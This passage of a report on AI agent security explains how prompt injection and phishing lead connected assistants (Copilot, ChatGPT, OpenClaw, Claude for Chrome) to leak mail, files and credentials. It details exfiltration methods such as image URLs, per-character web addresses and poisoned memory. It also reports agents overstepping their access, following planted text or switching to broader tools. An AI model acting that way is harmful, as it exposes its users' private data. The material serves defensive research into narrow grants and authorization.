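Dividing the three dangerous properties among several agents doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose one of Ana's sub-agents looks up terms on the web, another reads her drive, and a third writes and sends emails using what the first two report. Each has only one of the properties on its own, but an instruction from a web page can reach the third agent through the first agent's report, and the contents of a private file can reach it through the second's.

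*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) proposes a check for the whole team of agents. It maps the paths that text can take between them, then finds which agents untrusted text can reach and which agents private data can reach. The team breaks the Rule of Two if any agent in both groups can change something or send data out. Ana's sender is in both groups, so her team breaks the rule. She could fix this by having the web agent report only to her, as long as she didn't paste its findings into the sender's instructions.

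*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may keep running unnoticed after someone stops the agent that started them, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. Revoking the access token is a useful precaution because it cuts off every agent that relies on it.

### Resources acquired while running

Ana's assistant can gain access even when nobody changes its grant. If a client shares a folder with her, the assistant can read the files in it, and the client can add new text later. If Ana shares one of her own folders with a client, he can read anything the assistant saves there, so the drive becomes an exit channel. She doesn't see a new consent screen in either case.

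An agent can also acquire resources itself. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has permission to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computing environment. The agent orders the right product at the right price, but the environment arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The checks on the payment and the order still pass because they don't examine what the delivered environment can do.

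Zhu and Wang propose putting a separate program, called a broker, between the agent and the provider. The broker holds each new resource in quarantine while it checks the provider's records to find out what the resource can do. It then decides whether the agent may have the resource together with everything the agent already holds. If so, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, which checks each later use.

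The most useful part of the proposal is that it checks an agent's resources as a whole. A policy can let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing outside, but not both, whereas separate checks could approve each. The broker also keeps counting a resource after a refund, since its credential may still work.

In tests with five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, which looked only at details such as the price or the OAuth scope, accepted all 60, but Zhu and Wang had constructed the sequences to pass these checks. They also ran 18 cases on a local machine with containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start.

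These results show that the design does what its specification requires, but they are weak evidence about real agents because no model chose the actions and no outside provider took part. The safety proofs assume that every acquisition and later use passes through the broker, so they don't cover an agent with its own direct access to the network. The broker needs information that is hard to get. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 pieces of information in each of 32 public sources, mostly parts of technical protocols such as MCP, and 1,230 of the 1,248 entries were unavailable. A folder that a client shares with Ana could bypass the broker, because the assistant did nothing to acquire it.

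### Read-only connections

If Ana made all four connections read-only, the number of routes would fall to zero. Planted text could no longer make the assistant delete a file, send an email or leave a note for a later session.

A prompt injection could still affect what the assistant tells Ana. A line hidden in a contract might make the summary leave out a penalty clause or give a fraudster's bank details as the client's. Meta's Rule of Two doesn't aim to prevent misinformation in an answer, which Meta treats as a lower-consequence result of prompt injection. The harm could be serious if Ana is about to pay an invoice, but she can check the answer against the original document first.

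The larger problem is that read-only scopes restrict the four services but not the rest of the agent application, which may also be able to open web pages and display images.

### Links and images as exit channels

When a browser requests a page, it sends the full address to the website, which commonly records it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can use this to steal private data. The attacker plants text instructing the model to open an address on the attacker's site with the data added to the end, then reads the data in the site's records. Images work the same way, because the application has to request an image before displaying it. This can happen without the user noticing.

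Even an assistant that can't open web pages may put such a link in its answer, and the data leaves when the user clicks it. Willison counts this as external communication too.

A tool for reading the web therefore also sends data. If Ana added one to her four read-only services, the number of routes would rise from zero to four, one from each service to the web. This would complete the trifecta, even though she never granted a tool meant for sending data.

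Limiting the agent to well-known websites helps, but some of these sites forward visitors to other addresses. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which add to consent fatigue. OpenAI instead lets its agents open an address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded that exact address. The index has no access to users' conversations, so it is very unlikely to contain an address that includes Ana's salaries. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user gets a warning. Meta similarly suggests that a travel assistant shouldn't visit addresses it constructed itself.

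In principle, an attacker could still learn private information from which public address the agent opens. He could publish a thousand pages numbered 000 to 999, wait for the index to record them, and tell the agent to open the one that matches the first three digits of Ana's account number. Three such requests would reveal nine digits. OpenAI's check makes large thefts much harder, because stealing a long contract this way would take thousands of requests. But stealing a six-digit sign-in code would take only two.

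## Documented cases of connected agents exposing accounts

Most of the public evidence that connected agents can expose accounts comes from security researchers, who test attacks under controlled conditions and report them to the vendor before publishing. One of the best-known examples is EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an image URL to send data out.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

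Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then gives the model whatever looks relevant. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security exploited this process.

Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but an outsider can get text to it by emailing an employee. Aim's email read like instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let it through. To help it turn up in Copilot's searches for many different questions, the researchers made the email long and included sections on everyday subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave.

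When an employee later asked about one of these subjects, Copilot read the email and followed its instructions. It put the most sensitive information from its input into the address of an image in its answer. Two more defences failed to prevent the leak. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere, so the researchers could send the data through it without the employee clicking anything.

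An attacker could take only what was in the model's input at the time, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot had found for the question. One answer could therefore expose much less data than Copilot could access.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips images and less common links out of incoming email, and that Microsoft has reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

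Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was real-world in that it targeted a product thousands of businesses used, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had attacked its customers this way.

Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. If Copilot had been able to open fewer files, there would have been less to leak, but the attack could still have leaked whatever the employee asked about. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot shouldn't use email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. This would have stopped EchoLeak by restricting which material the agent may combine, without reducing how much it can open.

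Lists of approved sites have failed elsewhere too. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, in which a planted message made it submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. The assistant could load images from Google's documents site, which also hosts Google Forms, and Google Forms stores data included in a web address. Approving a site therefore means trusting every service that runs on it. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

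### ChatGPT's connectors and memory

In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, hidden text in an email made the agent search a connected Gmail account and open an attacker's web address with the stolen data added to it. In response, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing the web addresses it opens. The security company Radware then found a way around this restriction, which it describes in *ZombieAgent*.

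Radware's email supplied a complete set of addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the address for each character in turn, so it never had to change an address. This works the same way as the thousand numbered pages that could reveal an account number. The method is slow, but it is practical for short text such as passwords and names.

In Radware's tests, the user only had to ask ChatGPT for help with Gmail. ChatGPT then read the inbox, found the attacker's email and sent data out through OpenAI's servers before the user saw an answer. Radware mainly tested Gmail, but notes that attackers can also take private data from other connected services, such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and plant instructions in them.

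Radware also made the attack persist across chats by using ChatGPT's memory, which stores notes about the user. OpenAI blocked a chat from using memory after it had used a connector, but a chat could still use memory first and a connector afterward. Radware put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved the instructions to memory. From then on, before answering each message, ChatGPT looked up an email from the attacker and followed its instructions. In another test, Radware changed the medical history in a user's stored memories, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

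Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. OpenAI now restricts its agent from opening links in emails, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. This restriction is probably the check against an independent web index that OpenAI has since described.

A user who had connected only Gmail would still have exposed their mail, but not their files or code. The mailbox contained both the private data and the planted text, and ChatGPT's own web access provided a way to send the data out, so one connection was enough for the lethal trifecta. A narrower grant would not have protected the chat history or memory, because OpenAI stores these itself and no connector's scopes cover them.

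### From one spreadsheet to twelve

Narrower permissions would have helped users of ChatGPT for Google Sheets much more. The extension lets people ask ChatGPT to work on their spreadsheets, and more than 185,000 people downloaded it within a month of its 2026 launch.

*ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test of the ChatGPT extension for Google Sheets in which a user building a financial model imported outside data. The imported sheet contained an instruction in white text on a white background. When the user asked ChatGPT to help integrate the data, the instruction made it run a script that the attacker had written. The script ran with the extension's permissions and sent the financial model to the attacker's server.

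The model contained a link to a budget workbook. The script opened that workbook too, looked for more links, and continued until it had taken twelve workbooks.

This is a clear example of ambient authority. An outsider who found a link to a private workbook couldn't normally open it, but the script could, because the extension had permission to open workbooks across the user's account. If the extension had been able to open only the workbook the user was working on, the attacker would have got that workbook but not the ones it linked to. Google's `drive.file` scope already limits access this way.

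The user in PromptArmor's test had also told the extension not to make edits without approval. The script ran anyway, because an approval setting can block only actions that have to pass through it. Pressing the stop button didn't interrupt the script either.

The script could also cover the ChatGPT sidebar with a fake one that the attacker controls. PromptArmor warns that the attacker could use the fake sidebar to prompt the user to "reconnect" other services, so an attacker who started with access to one service might gain access to several more.

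PromptArmor reported the problem to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and followed up twice. By 27 May, when it published its findings, it had received only an automated reply. Companies could turn the extension off for their staff in the meantime.

### Emails that simply ask

Some attacks need no hidden text. In June 2026 the security company Varonis set up an assistant called Pinchy on OpenClaw, the agent platform that Summer Yue had used. Pinchy managed a Gmail inbox full of invented business data and could browse the web, run commands and use Google's workplace services. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) reports how Pinchy handled four kinds of phishing email.

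A stranger emailed from an outside Gmail address, posing as Dan, the team lead, and said he needed access to a test system during an emergency. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent the stranger cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins in plain text. In another email, the sender casually asked for that week's customer export for a presentation. Pinchy sent it, exposing the contact details and contract dates of 247 customers.

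Pinchy was more careful with technical tricks. When a malicious application requested access through Google's genuine consent screen, Pinchy checked where the application would send the user afterwards, found the site suspicious and stopped. When an email offered a gift card, Pinchy, under ordinary instructions, opened the link and entered made-up login details before it recognised the fraud. Under stricter instructions to watch for phishing and verify senders, it refused at once.

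The stricter instructions didn't help against Dan or the request for customer data. Both models Varonis tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were vulnerable to this kind of request. Willison's example of a test OpenClaw assistant that withstood 6,000 emails involved a different model and a simpler rule against revealing credentials because of an email. Pinchy had to judge whether a sender was genuine, and an emergency was enough to make it skip that step. The two models Varonis tested have since had successors, and Varonis gives a verdict for each scenario rather than a success rate, so its results are better evidence of a type of weakness than of how common it is.

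Varonis calls these attacks "agent phishing" and distinguishes them from prompt injection, though it says some of its scenarios fall in between. The distinction matters for filters, because a filter that checks for planted commands may miss a polite request. It matters little for the agent's authority, because in both cases a stranger writes text and the agent uses its owner's access to do what the stranger wants.

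Disconnecting Pinchy's other services wouldn't have protected the passwords or the customer list, because Varonis had put them in the mailbox, which Pinchy needed for its job. Many real mailboxes hold similar data. Ana's 40,000 messages probably include a few passwords.

OpenClaw's developers had no software flaw to patch, so Varonis recommends changing how organisations set up their agents. An agent should need a person's approval before it writes to an address for the first time, which would have stopped both thefts. Its access to company data should also depend on who triggered the task, so that it can search less data in response to a stranger's email than to a colleague's request.

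### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

An outsider can also misuse an agent's authority without misleading the model. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension works in the user's browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported Manifold Security's finding that another browser extension could start some of Claude's tasks by faking a click.

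After researchers found an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, which let other browser extensions send Claude any instruction, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three of these involve reading the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A task starts when someone clicks a specific button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a person or a program made a click, but the Claude extension didn't check. Any other extension with permission to run code on claude.ai could therefore start a task by creating the button and clicking it.

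Going through Claude lets the attacker's extension reach the mail with permission only for claude.ai, because it uses Claude's access to Gmail. Without Claude, the extension would need permission to read Gmail pages.

The attack has more in common with cross-site request forgery than with indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classifies it. Anthropic wrote the instruction that Claude follows, and no text from the attacker reaches the model, so training a model to resist planted text wouldn't stop the attack. It worked with all three Claude models Manifold tried. LayerX, which discovered the earlier ClaudeBleed flaw, described that flaw as a confused deputy problem.

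By default, Claude asks the user for approval before it reads anything, so the fake click only opens a request that the user can refuse. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rates the flaw at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on. Manifold's demonstration, as The Hacker News describes it, shows that a fake click can start a task, but not that the attacker receives the contents of the mailbox.

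Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News found that the version released on 7 July still accepted fake clicks. The flaw remained unpatched as of 14 July.

Arntz (2026), in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, advises users to limit which services the assistant can access. This would leave the flaw in place but give an attacker less to read. Anthropic's list of nine tasks also narrows access in a way, by restricting what an outsider can ask for, although the browser stays signed in to the same accounts.

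Other companies' products have similar weaknesses. In September, researchers showed that one extension could take over AI features in five products based on Chromium, the software behind Google's browser (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). Some demonstrations reached files and sensors on the user's device.

### Salesloft Drift's stolen tokens

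The attackers in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach didn't need to mislead an agent. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat product, which business customers connect to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep records of their own customers. Between March and June 2025, the attackers got into Salesloft's development platform and stole the access tokens for these connections, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

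*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, including records of users, sales and support cases. They then searched the exports for passwords and keys to other services, so the access a company had granted to a chat product could give them a way into its other systems.

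In its own account, Google says the attackers took data from "numerous corporate Salesforce instances" (an instance is one customer's copy of Salesforce), but not how many organisations lost data. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) puts the number in the hundreds and attributes that figure to Google.

On 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

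The attackers presented Drift's tokens to Salesforce themselves, so neither a more robust model nor an approval prompt in Drift would have made a difference. A stolen token's scopes and the service's own checks determine what an attacker can do with it. If Drift's tokens hadn't covered support cases, for example, the attackers couldn't have used them to export any.

The breach also affected some Google accounts but did much less damage there. On 9 August the attackers used Drift's tokens to read email in what Google calls "a very small number" of Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts connected to Drift, not others at the same company. This supports the case for granting narrow access, although the number may also be small because few customers had connected their email.

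Any company that stores its customers' tokens, including one that makes agents, runs a similar risk. Someone who stole the tokens for Ana's assistant could read her drive without using prompt injection.

### What narrower grants would have changed

The table compares the six cases. Only Salesloft Drift is a confirmed attack on real customers, and the others are demonstrations.

| Case | Way in | Way out | Vendor's response | Effect of a narrower grant |
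|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from a stranger | Image address | Fixed in May 2025 | Less to leak, but the attack still works |
| ZombieAgent | Email or shared file | A series of web addresses | Fixed in December 2025 | Protects other services, but not the mailbox or memory |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Imported spreadsheet | Attacker's script | Automated reply only by 27 May 2026 | One workbook lost instead of twelve |
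| OpenClaw tests | Email posing as a colleague | Reply by email | No software flaw to patch | None, unless it limits the mailbox or sending |
| Claude for Chrome | Fake click by another extension | Not demonstrated | No patch by 14 July 2026 | Fewer accounts to read |
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen access tokens | Direct export | Tokens revoked in August 2025 | Less data lost for each token |

Narrower access helps most when an attacker could otherwise move from one item to many, as with the linked workbooks and the Salesforce records. It helps least when the agent's job requires access to a mailbox that contains both the planted text and the valuable data.

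### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, OpenAI hadn't yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale, but many more signs of it have appeared since. Google searched a collection of two to three billion web pages a month for planted instructions, and both Google and the security company Forcepoint found them on public sites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026).

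Criminals have also started to sell tools for such attacks. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sellers advertise them on closed forums and charge by subscription. Proofpoint, the security company that found the tools, describes the methods as "still experimental".

By autumn, real attackers were planting text in emails, the same route that EchoLeak and ZombieAgent used. In early October, the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for human readers (Mascellino (2026), *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). A few days later, the antivirus company Malwarebytes warned about emails of this kind (Arntz (2026), *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*).

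These findings are good evidence that people have attempted prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in an email proves only that its sender hoped an assistant would follow it. The evidence that such attempts have emptied real accounts is much weaker.

Some sources do not clearly separate demonstrations from actual thefts. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that data thefts "had already occurred" before OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Radware's own report describes only demonstrations.

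Successful thefts could also go unnoticed. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent sent data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have no record of it. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. Vendors can search their own logs once they know what to look for, but outsiders have to rely on what the vendors report.

Demonstrations are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, because researchers choose the conditions and mostly publish what works. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that broke agents in about ten days in July 2026. That count is a better indication of how many researchers are looking for attacks than of how many users have lost data.

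Criminals may also have had easier options than prompt injection. The attackers who breached Drift used stolen tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. Such tokens work every time until someone revokes them, and they don't depend on a model following planted text.

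## Replacing whole-account access with narrow grants

Ana's assistant can read 52,000 files and messages, although it needs only three contracts. She can disconnect whole accounts or set finer limits, down to a single file or payment. Finer limits usually protect her better, but they take more effort from her or from the companies that run the services.

### Fewer connections and read-only scopes

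If Ana disconnects her mailbox, the assistant loses access to 40,000 messages and can no longer email out what it reads elsewhere. She then has to answer her email herself or reconnect the account each time she wants help. Disconnecting makes the most sense for accounts the assistant rarely uses.

A read-only scope for the drive would protect her files from deletion and changes but not from theft, and the assistant couldn't save a finished summary there.

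A product's feature list doesn't always show what its token allows, so users can't always tell whether a connection is read-only. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their tools needed, and found that six connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting emails. The permissions allowed 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector included an optional scope for changing and deleting files. The companies may have corrected these connectors since.

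### Selected files and sites

Google's `drive.file` scope works well with a file picker, a window in which the user selects files for an application. Ana would select her three contracts, and the assistant could then open only those and any files it had created itself. A search with this token wouldn't find `Salaries 2026`, even if the model followed a planted instruction to look for it. If Ana also disconnects the mailbox, her expected exposure falls from 120 items to 0.03. She would have to make a few clicks for each task, and a few more if a contract refers to an annex she didn't select.

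This works only if the application has no broader scope. The two scopes in Google's setup guide for the Drive server would still let the assistant read the whole drive, so Ana would need an application that requests only `drive.file`.

Access to a selected file normally lasts as long as the connection. If Ana selects three new files every working day, the assistant can read 750 files after 250 working days. That is only about 6% of the drive, but it includes most of her recent work.

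Microsoft's `Sites.Selected` permission does something similar for SharePoint, a service in which companies keep documents on separate internal sites. An application with this permission can't open a site until an administrator gives it a role there, such as reading or writing. If Ana's firm had one site for each client, her assistant could work on one client's documents without access to anyone else's. She would only have to set this up once for each client, so it suits recurring work better than a file picker. However, the assistant could read everything on the site, so the protection depends on how carefully the firm has sorted its files.

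### A separate account for the assistant

Ana could also create a new account for the assistant and share files with it, as she might with a temporary employee. Even a broad scope such as `drive.readonly` would then cover only what she had shared. If she shared a folder of 200 documents, her expected exposure would be two items. The assistant would also have its own address, so clients could see which emails came from it.

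Companies can do the same with a managed identity, an account that belongs to a piece of software. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without its own identity and narrow roles may be able to read or change sensitive data that nobody meant it to use.

The main drawback for Ana is that she has to share files beforehand and remember to stop sharing them later. Sharing an agent among several people is also risky. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, a common mistake is to make every call with the agent's permissions without identifying the user to the service. If Ana's translators used the assistant too, she could keep them from seeing salaries by giving the payroll work to a second agent with its own account.

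### Short-lived tokens

If the application had no refresh token, a thief could use Ana's stolen access token for at most an hour. In the Salesloft Drift breach, tokens like this would probably have expired before the attackers used them.

Short-lived tokens would make the user sign in every hour, and any job that runs overnight would fail. They also do little about prompt injection, because an assistant following injected instructions can open and send a file within seconds.

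MCP's developers have been making long-lived connections easier. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project, the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 documents how applications can request refresh tokens, partly because agents' tasks may take a long time.

### Scopes requested as needed

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that an application start with a few low-risk scopes and request more when it needs them. If the agent tries an operation that its token doesn't cover, the server refuses and lists the missing scopes. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells applications to treat this list as authoritative for that request. The application then asks the user to approve the scopes. Ana's assistant might get permission to read her drive when she first asked for a summary, and permission to send email only when she first asked for a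 reply.

Other parts of the same advice make the grants broader. Servers should include related scopes in each request so that users see fewer prompts. If a server doesn't specify any scopes at the start, the application requests every scope the server advertises. When an application requests a new scope, it should also include all the scopes it requested before, so that the user doesn't lose permissions already granted. After a few weeks of varied work, Ana's assistant could have nearly the same access as if she had approved everything on the first day.

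*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this accumulation by counting the permissions available but not needed at each step of a task. Suppose a task has three steps (reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message), each with its own permission. Granting all three at the start leaves two unneeded permissions at every step, or six in total. Granting each when the agent first needs it leaves none at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, or three in total. Also withdrawing each one after its step leaves none.

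For a task with *n* such steps, the totals are *n*(*n* − 1), half of that, and zero. In Yu and colleagues' twelve invented workflows, which had four to seven steps, the totals averaged 26, 13 and 0. Requesting scopes as needed thus keeps the agent from holding permissions before it needs them, but not after it has finished with them.

These averages follow from how the researchers built the workflows, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is in practice. Yu and colleagues also ran a small test in which a model managed a simulated mailbox. After the model sent an approved email, it received a delivery receipt containing a planted instruction to send another to an outsider. It sent the second email in all nine attacked runs in which the permission to send remained active, and in none of the three in which the permission had expired. The test used one workflow and one small,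 older model, Qwen2 7B. The expiring permissions also relied on the researchers' own list of what each step required, which a real system would have to work out for itself.

### MiniScope

MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues' system, works out a small set of scopes from the agent's plan. It sits between the agent and the connected services and keeps the access tokens. The agent submits a list of the operations it intends to use, and MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each one. It then asks the user to approve any new scopes once, for the current session or permanently. From then on, it checks every call against the approved scopes.

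To choose the scopes, MiniScope solves a standard optimisation problem:

minimise Σ *c*(*s*) · *x*(*s*), over every scope *s*

Here *x*(*s*) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and *c*(*s*) is the number of operations the scope allows. The selected scopes have to cover every operation in the plan.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant more scopes than a plan needs. Suppose the first operation in a plan can use either scope P, which allows four operations, or scope R, which allows five, and the second operation requires R. Choosing separately would grant both P and R, although R alone is enough. This kind of overlap is common, as 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar have several alternative scopes.

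MiniScope's formula counts an operation twice if two selected scopes allow it. Two overlapping scopes with four operations each count as eight, so MiniScope would select a single scope with six operations instead, even if the first two together allowed only five. MiniScope also doesn't address Xu's finding that a task may have no single smallest grant.

Like Xu's measure of reach, the formula ignores how many items a scope covers. It rates Google Calendar's scope for reading events on public calendars as broader than the one for reading events on all calendars, because the first works with more operations. For Ana's contracts, MiniScope would probably choose `drive.readonly` over `drive.file`. The agent then couldn't reach her mailbox during the task, which is useful, but it could read her whole drive.

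Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, using requests written by a language model. MiniScope increased running time by 1% to 6%. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. Commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's choice in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models matched it in 20% to 34%. A small optimisation program is therefore a better tool for choosing scopes than a language model of that period.

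In one example from the MiniScope paper, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards, so the agent adds a deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user to approve sending and deleting messages, and the user can refuse. But the user asked for a reply and probably expects a request for permission to send, so the mention of deleting is the only sign of the attack.

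MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has approved. If Ana had approved reading the drive, a planted line could still make her assistant read `Salaries 2026` during that session.

### Paying $100 to Bob

A deeper objection to scopes, made in *Beyond OAuth*, is that a scope covers an operation, such as transferring money, but not its arguments, such as the amount and the recipient. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the agent also has permission to send $5,000 to a stranger.

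Finer scopes don't solve this. A bank that offered 20 spending limits for each of 1,000 recipients would need 20,000 scopes, and a $500 limit would still let the agent send $499 when the user had asked for $100. Some amounts also can't be known when the task begins.

The paper's alternative, PAuth, treats the user's request as the permission. In its main example, the user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account.

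1. The user approves the text of the request and signs it digitally, so the agent can't change it. Both banks receive the signed text.
2. At Chase, a language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then works out which call Chase should expect, which is a transfer to the user's Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
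3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a digital signature that links the number to this query.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature and the condition, calculates that a quarter of $1,200 is $300, and makes the payment.

If planted text makes the agent request $301, or a transfer to John, the call doesn't match and Chase asks the user about it. This works even if an attacker controls the agent completely. Chase's model also never sees the web pages and emails that the agent reads, so text planted there can't mislead it. PAuth therefore checks whether a call serves the user's purpose, a check that connected agents usually lack.

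### Testing PAuth

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping. They also tested it on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for instance by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls, meaning it would ask the user about them.

PAuth's perfect score depends on carefully worded tasks. One original task was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in someone else's message. The reworded version gives her name, her email address and two channels. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100 tasks and asked the user about the other 29. It is reasonable to ask when a request is this vague, but people often write requests this way.

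PAuth also requires each service to have a language model that translates requests correctly, and to be honest about its own data. Translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average, depending on the model. Four models made no errors in testing, although the researchers acknowledge that the tasks were favourable. A translation error would usually lead to an extra question, because PAuth only allows calls that match the translated request. Services also see the text of the request, so Chase would learn why the user was making the payment.

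The user has to read each request carefully before signing it, because a mistake would grant the wrong permission. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for more than the user intended. They also want researchers to measure how often systems like this refuse legitimate calls and how much work they create for users, as well as how many attacks they stop.

If Google Drive supported PAuth, Ana could name her three contracts in the request, and Drive would flag any attempt to open `Salaries 2026`. She would get the protection of a file picker without having to use one. PAuth would help less with her email, because it treats anything a language model writes as unpredictable, so no call containing such text can match. The assistant would presumably have to ask her before sending any reply it had written.

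### Rich Authorization Requests

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension standardized in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets an application specify details such as an amount and a recipient's account number when it asks for permission. The user can then approve a $100 payment to Bob, and the bank can limit the token to that payment.

*Beyond OAuth* objects that all the values have to be known when the user gives permission. To pay a quarter of a balance, the agent would have to look up the balance and then ask the user to approve the amount. The paper says a longer task would require approval at every step. This is too pessimistic when the details are known in advance, because a single request can list several payments.

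| | Ordinary scope | Rich Authorization Requests | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | Transfers in general | Particular amounts and recipients | The task as written |
| Paying a quarter of a balance | The agent can send any amount | The user approves the amount once it is known | The bank calculates the amount |
| What the service needs | A list of scopes | Support for detailed requests | A language model and signed data from other services |

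For a payment of a known amount, Rich Authorization Requests provides most of PAuth's protection without a language model at the bank. PAuth's advantage is greatest when one service's answer determines what another should do.

### Agents that choose broad tools

Adding a narrow tool doesn't help much if the agent can still use a broad one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the narrow ones sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often a model used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

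Six models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors greatly increased the use of broad tools. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so the exact rates are out of date. An attacker could exploit the habit of switching tools after two failures, and a faulty connection could trigger it. If Ana's assistant had one tool for selected files and another for the whole drive, a few errors from the first might be enough to make it use the second. Switching isn't unreasonable, though, and some users would prefer it to an unfinished task.

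Telling the models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so after repeated errors. Training them specifically to do this worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily broad tools to 27.0%. General safety training didn't reliably help. It made another model, Qwen2.5-7B, much less willing to carry out harmful requests, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

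### Hiding risky tools

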